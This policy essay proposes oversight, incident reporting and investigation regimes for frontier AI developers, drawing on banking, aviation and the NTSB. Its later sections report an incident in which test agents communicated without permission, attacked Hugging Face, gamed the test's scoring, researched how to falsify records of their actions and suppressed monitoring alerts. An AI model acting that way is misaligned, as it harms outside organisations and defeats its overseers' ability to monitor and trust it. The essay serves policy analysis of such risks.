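On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

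1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

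The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open turning its terms into law. It carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

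Banks have used similar layers for years. Silicon Valley Bank had risk controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board risk committee. Yet it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and its auditor, KPMG, gave its accounts a clean opinion two weeks before the bank failed. The layers are worth having, but the accord gives no one outside the company the power to make it fix problems.

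The administration continued to prefer voluntary agreements. In October, Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some leading AI companies as a step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. Parts of the industry now want more than voluntary agreements. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

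### Who pays and who appoints

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists five questions that Hassabis's plan leaves open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They apply to embedded evaluators too. The existing arrangements answer the practical parts of them very differently:

| Question | Bank supervision | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | METR at Anthropic |
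|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly banks, through compulsory charges, and the Federal Reserve | Member firms, through compulsory fees | AI developers | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models |
| Who chooses the supervisor? | Government agencies | FINRA, under a board with a public majority | A board with an independent majority | Anthropic |
| What access is guaranteed? | All records, by law | All records relevant to an inquiry | None at first; later, access for tests before release | Whatever the agreement allows |
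| Who may publish? | The agency, but ratings stay secret | FINRA publishes most disciplinary decisions | Not settled | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who can stop work? | The agency | FINRA, subject to SEC review | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Only Anthropic |

Industry funding isn't always a problem. The OCC gets most of its budget from the banks it supervises. But a regulator that depends on a few large payers has reason to keep them happy. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, received 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue from Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency two years later. If five AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would provide 20 per cent of its revenue.

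Washington Mutual's fees gave it influence partly because a savings institution could change its charter and move to another regulator, taking its fees with it. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. An AI statute should therefore fix the levy and allow only one supervisor, so that a developer could not withhold its money or take it to another regulator. This remedy differs from pooled payments, which would keep companies from choosing their own auditors.

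The Council on Foreign Relations would also bar AI companies from funding the standards that define "safe" and "tested", but would let them pay for shared testing equipment. This makes sense because a developer gains more from a lenient definition than from a faulty computer that every evaluator uses and can inspect.

Independent board seats help less than they seem to. The council warns of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from the public's priorities. In frontier AI, many of the people with the right expertise have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. Board members should have to sell any shares in developers before they join.

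The resident team faces the pressure that Beim described, since its members see the company's staff every day and may come to share their assumptions. Nuclear regulators limit their resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. AI changes much faster, so a team might rotate its members every two years, staggering the changes so that somebody always knows the company well. A second team from headquarters could review a sample of the resident team's findings each year, including those it decided to drop.

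### Access and publication

Continuing access shortens the time before anyone notices a fault. If faults arise at random and a check always catches them, the average fault lasts half the interval between checks, plus the time it takes to repair:

average duration = *T*/2 + *R*

Here *T* is the time between checks and *R* is the time to repair the fault.

| How often someone checks | Time to repair | Average duration of a fault |
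|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 30 days | 213 days |
| Once a week | 30 days | 34 days |
| Once a week | 16 months | 491 days |

The last row uses the time from the first findings about Silicon Valley Bank's cash planning to the bank's failure. Checking weekly but repairing slowly is worse than checking once a year and repairing quickly.

Supervisors can already check some things weekly, such as whether filters work, whether staff have bypassed a control and which models can reach the company's training code. They cannot check loss-of-control risk in the same way because, as the council notes, frontier assessment is not a settled science. For that risk, a resident team would do better to ask, as bank examiners do about management, whether the company looks for bad news and what it does when it finds some.

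A supervisory team inside a developer needs a legal right to read documents, attend meetings, question staff in private and run its own tests, including on models the company never plans to release. The developer will always know more than its supervisors, and its managers can still have unrecorded conversations. But when supervisors can ask for anything, the developer will find it harder to prepare than it would for a predictable inspection.

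Teams of 20 at five companies would need only 100 people in total, but the council considers people who can test these models the scarcest resource. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The council warns that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If evaluators work on the company's equipment, as METR's do, sensitive files stay in the building, but the company could watch what the evaluators read. The law should forbid managers from monitoring them, and a separate security office could keep the access logs.

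Bank supervisors keep their findings secret partly to prevent runs. AI developers have no depositors, so this reason doesn't apply to them, although trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses do need protection. Secrecy also hides supervisors' own mistakes. Silicon Valley Bank's customers didn't know about its 31 open supervisory findings, so they couldn't ask why nobody had forced the bank to fix the problems.

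An AI supervisor could publish the number of serious findings at each company and how many were overdue. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures. The supervisor could release a fuller account after the company had fixed the problem. The resident team would decide what it needed to disclose, and a government security office, rather than the company, would decide what was too dangerous to publish.

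Some openness would also make the supervisor more legitimate. The council doubts that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. It also thinks the public would distrust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A supervisor of catastrophic risk could let specialists from allied governments join some examinations. It can't cover all the other subjects well, but it could leave them to the agencies that already handle them.

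### Who can stop the work

Embedded evaluators and government supervisors need different powers. A private evaluator such as METR should be able to report a danger to an agency without asking the company first. The order to stop should come from a public official whom a court can overrule. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes resident federal examiners, who would link reports from inside the company more directly to the officials who can order it to stop.

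Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had strong powers but were reluctant to use them, so writing the same powers into an AI law would not be enough. Congress dealt with similar reluctance after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Since 1991, regulators have had to restrict a bank once its capital falls below set levels, and generally have to close it within 90 days if almost none is left. But this rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the official measure of its capital left out most of the losses on its bonds.

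AI has no measure as good as bank capital, so missed deadlines should trigger automatic restrictions. Each serious finding would have a repair deadline. A developer that missed it could not give the affected model new internal uses, customers or tools until the supervisor confirmed the repair. The supervisor could extend the deadline only in writing, with reasons. For an urgent danger, such as an agent breaking into other systems, the agency could stop the model at once and defend the decision in court within days.

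A rule like this would sometimes delay a harmless model over a minor fault, and bank supervisors face a similar complaint. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks, after its new vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued that they spent too much time on paperwork and procedure. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division by about 30 per cent. Bowman had a point, since a long list of findings can distract from the one that matters, as it may have done at Silicon Valley Bank. The automatic trigger should therefore apply only to findings that a senior official has classed as serious.

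The Federal Reserve's change of direction also shows how much supervision depends on who is in charge. Federal AI testing is even more vulnerable to changes in leadership. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had worked for Anthropic, and that his successor resigned after about three months. An official with access to every developer's secrets and broad discretion to stop their work could punish a company for its politics or protect a favoured one.

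For frontier AI, a public agency is a better choice than a private body under government oversight. A private body would be more independent of the president, but a handful of firms could dominate it, and the power to stop a model needs government review anyway. The agency's head should have a fixed term, and its budget should come from the levy so that neither the White House nor a developer could withhold its funding. Whenever a resident team asked for an order to stop work, the agency would have to publish its decision and reasons within a few weeks, even if it refused.

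## Reporting near misses and investigating accidents

A supervisor inside one AI developer may discover that an agent can leave its test environment, and make the company close the gap within days. A rival running similar tests won't learn about the gap unless someone tells it. US airlines had no reliable way to share such warnings in 1974, when a crash killed 92 people about six weeks after another airline's crew had survived the same mistake.

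### The crash behind confidential reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a ridge in Virginia. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, which they took to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet. That autumn, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. They told their company, but no mechanism existed for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

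The FAA started a reporting programme the following year, but few pilots want to confess a mistake to the agency that can suspend their licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of American pilots, quotes the FAA admitting that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA knew a great deal about aviation and had no power over pilots, so the FAA asked it to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

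NASA removes the names of people and companies from each report, and the FAA may not ask for anything that would reveal them. Under the FAA's limited immunity, someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they filed a report within 10 days. The FAA must also not have found them in violation during the previous five years (NASA, 2016). The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still investigate the event using evidence from other sources.

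### From a pilot's report to an alert

Suppose a pilot landing at night lines up with a taxiway instead of the runway because the taxiway's lights are brighter, and notices just in time to climb away. She describes the event on a NASA form and writes her name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she filed.

Analysts with long experience as pilots or controllers then read the report. Some years ago the system's director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20 per cent. When a report is fully processed, an analyst calls the person who filed it to clear up questions, writes a summary and adds it to a public database. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts whoever can remove it, in this case the airport and the FAA.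 The alert would describe the lights without identifying the pilot, and NASA can't make anyone act on it.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 every working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) reported that officials expected to send about 243 alerts that year. That is roughly one alert for every 437 reports. The other reports are still useful when taken together. One pilot who confuses a taxiway with a runway may just be tired, but 30 who do it at the same airport suggest a problem with the lights. As with laboratory infections, though, a rise in the total may only mean that people are reporting more.

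### How much safer shared data made flying

In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80 per cent within ten years. From 1998 to 2008, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent. The team studied past crashes, picked out the most common causes and agreed on remedies. One was a warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a map of the ground ahead, which would probably have saved TWA Flight 514.

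The FAA attributes the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other changes, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. At first, the team relied mainly on accident investigations. The large system for pooling flight data and safety reports from many airlines began only in 2007, too late to explain much of a fall that ended in 2008. The 83 per cent fall is therefore good evidence of what an industry and its regulator can do when they study the same data and agree on remedies, but much weaker evidence that near-miss reports in particular improve safety.

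### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

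Within six weeks, the NTSB had found a pattern of close approaches in existing records. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 airline flights, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

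Many of the 15,214 encounters were legal, since pilots who can see each other are allowed to pass quite close, and this may have made the total look less alarming. The 85 closest are harder to excuse. The helicopter route also passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even if both crews flew exactly as their charts allowed, their aircraft could pass only about 75 feet apart.

The board's final report is nearly 400 pages long, Skores reported for CNN. The board first cited the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to an approach path and its failure to review such routes regularly, according to the finding of probable cause quoted in AeroXplorer's *100% 防げた*. It also faulted the FAA for not acting on earlier recommendations and for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board made 48 new safety recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision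 was preventable*.

The FAA already had the records, and investigators needed only weeks to identify the danger in them. An AI regulator could likewise overlook a danger recorded in its own incident database. It should assign each recurring danger to a named official, who would have to say by a fixed date what the agency will do about it.

### How the NTSB investigates

Congress passed a law in 1974 separating the NTSB from the Transportation Department, because investigators may have to blame one of the department's agencies, as they did after the Washington collision. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them.

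Investigators recover two recorders from a crashed airliner. One stores measurements such as the aircraft's height, speed and control positions, and the other records sound in the cockpit. US law bars the NTSB from releasing the sound recording to the public, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots accepted the microphones partly because of such limits.

The NTSB is too small to employ an expert on every aircraft and engine, so it makes the organizations involved in an accident parties to the investigation. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions provide specialists, who help collect the facts and may propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. The parties can't send lawyers or insurers. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks the rules, as it did in 2018 when Tesla published information about the investigation of a fatal car crash without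 the board's approval.

Board members decide the findings in public. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, said at the start of the January 2026 meeting on the Washington collision that members and staff had not previously met to discuss the draft report. Board members vote on the probable cause, which explains the accident but does not determine who must pay for it. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims' families can still sue and use the underlying facts.

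The board can't enforce its recommendations, but the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to those it receives and explain any refusal. The board can also make recommendations before its final report. In March 2025 it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned, and the FAA agreed.

### A four-day deadline in finance

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to tell investors about a material cyber incident. They had to describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but could leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The US attorney general could allow a delay to protect national security or public safety.

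The four days began when the company decided an incident was material, not when it discovered the incident. The SEC told companies to decide "without unreasonable delay", but a company that investigated slowly still had more time to disclose. Companies also complained that early disclosure could help attackers. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a criminal group that had broken into the software company MeridianLink reported the company to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. Five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule in 2025.

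A rule for AI can avoid the first problem by counting the reporting deadline from discovery of the incident, and the second by requiring the early report to go to an agency in confidence. The rule should also cover harm to outsiders, which a test of financial materiality can miss.

### Incident duties in AI laws

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. New York will allow 72 hours, according to CSIS.

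The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law. The exemption protects sensitive details, but LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report. LawAI also notes that a substantial danger to the public is not in itself something a company must report, and that outside evaluators who report such a danger have no protection from retaliation.

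In Europe, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to file a first report on disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

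The European definition covers more kinds of harm than California's, and much smaller harms, but the harm must generally have occurred. A model that escaped its developer's control and did no damage would be a near miss, and neither law clearly requires the developer to report it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research model. It launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

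Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had included some programs that nobody could break into by the permitted method. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face thought they were after the answers, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

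| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents begin using a shared message board without permission |
| 11 July | Agents begin the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the intrusion, announces it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that state law did not require a report |
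| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their accounts |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) on behalf of several states cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. The intruders reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no damage to its other public services. From 13 to 19 July, agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

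Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident show why:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
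| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED interprets the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the investigators found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, though the state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A reporting duty shouldn't depend on such a narrow legal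 distinction when a company has 15 days to decide.

Europe's rules might have covered the attack, since OpenAI had signed the code, which lists cyberattacks. But only about 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to such a model. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August.

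SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either, including cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI itself asked for a stronger law in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The simplest change would be to require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, leaves its test environment or disables monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The duty would apply during tests too, because developers are most likely to discover such behaviour then.

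### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. The three investigators read messages between agents, studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 of those records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a much broader set after they pointed out the gap.

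The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. They estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity, and could not rule out that agents had altered some of those records.

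| Question | NTSB investigation | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate? | The NTSB | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | OpenAI, which limited it to 26 June to 13 July |
| Does it cover the company's decisions? | Yes | No |
| What are the main records? | Protected flight recorders, wreckage and interviews | Logs that OpenAI collected, messages and interviews |
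| Who controls publication? | The NTSB | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
| How long did it take? | About a year for the Washington collision | Six days on site within three weeks |

The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent a repetition, which are the most important matters for a regulator. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Researchers at the company told the investigators that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least that month. Like United's near miss in 1974, this activity was a warning before the serious event. An investigator with the NTSB's powers would ask who knew about the activity and why the July test went ahead.

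Wijk and colleagues also knew that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgments during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation to investigate, so it can offend an airline without jeopardizing its next investigation.

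The investigation still had value, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agents did. OpenAI also gave the team records it could have withheld. METR has since called for fuller inquiries that trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that these inquiries could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

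A statute could give a public body the right to begin such an inquiry, secure the records and question staff. Developers would also need an equivalent of the flight recorder, copying every agent's actions, with exact times, to a separate system that neither the agents nor the staff running the test could alter. The records at OpenAI lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Companies could send technical experts, as parties do in an air accident investigation, but could not set the inquiry's scope or write its conclusions.

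### Candour and liability

State legal action against OpenAI began before the company had published its full account. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

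The lawsuit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be at least $265,000. It could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any resulting profits and change its practices.

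OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers may conclude it is safer to publish less.

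But the case also gives developers a reason to disclose more. If the allegation about the 80 incidents is true, OpenAI faces legal trouble partly because of what it left out. No court has ruled on the claims yet, so it is unclear which lesson the industry will draw.

Aviation rules protect people who report incidents, but don't excuse everything they report. The FAA can't use a pilot's ASRS report against them, but it can still use radar records of the same flight. An AI law could similarly bar regulators from using an incident report as evidence in a penalty case if it was filed promptly, while letting them gather the same facts elsewhere. A developer that hid an incident would lose this protection and face a separate penalty for hiding it. Victims such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test, should keep their right to sue.

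Immunity for companies needs tighter limits than immunity for individuals, because a company may save money by leaving a fault in place, while a pilot who reports a mistake has usually gained nothing from it. The FAA lets airlines avoid fines if they voluntarily disclose a violation, stop it at once and correct the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's consent. It later paid $7.5 million to settle the case. An AI developer should lose any protection if it continues the dangerous work before fixing the problem.

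### Reporting among a handful of developers

Removing names from a report protects an AI developer much less than it protects a pilot reporting to ASRS, who is one of hundreds of thousands. If a public summary said only that agents at one of five developers had left their test environment, a reader would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the developer. If it added that the agents had broken into a platform for sharing models, everyone would know which developer it was. Colleagues could identify an individual reporter even more easily, since perhaps a dozen people had worked on the test.

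An AI reporting system would also receive far fewer reports than ASRS. If five developers each reported 80 incidents, the total would be 400, slightly fewer than ASRS receives in a working day. But analysts could read every report closely, which NASA's staff can't do.

Small groups of companies can share safety information without anonymity. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from mishaps with its members. The utilities cooperate because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against them all. But most of them were local monopolies when they created the institute, and they also had to report serious events to the government. AI developers compete directly, and an incident report may show rivals how a developer trains its models. If reporting were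 purely voluntary, companies would probably report the incidents they found least embarrassing.

A law could therefore create two reporting channels. Companies would have to report defined incidents and near misses to the regulator under their own names within 72 hours of discovery, and add details later. Staff and outside evaluators could report confidentially to a separate body with no power to punish anyone, as pilots report to NASA. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could fill this role only if it never gained the power to block models.

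The neutral body would publish a description of the danger without recounting the incident that revealed it. In May 2026 it could have warned every developer, without mentioning OpenAI, that agents in separate tests might find ways to communicate, and asked them all to check. Each developer would have to reply by a set date, stating what it had checked and found, so that the body could tell which companies had acted on the warning.
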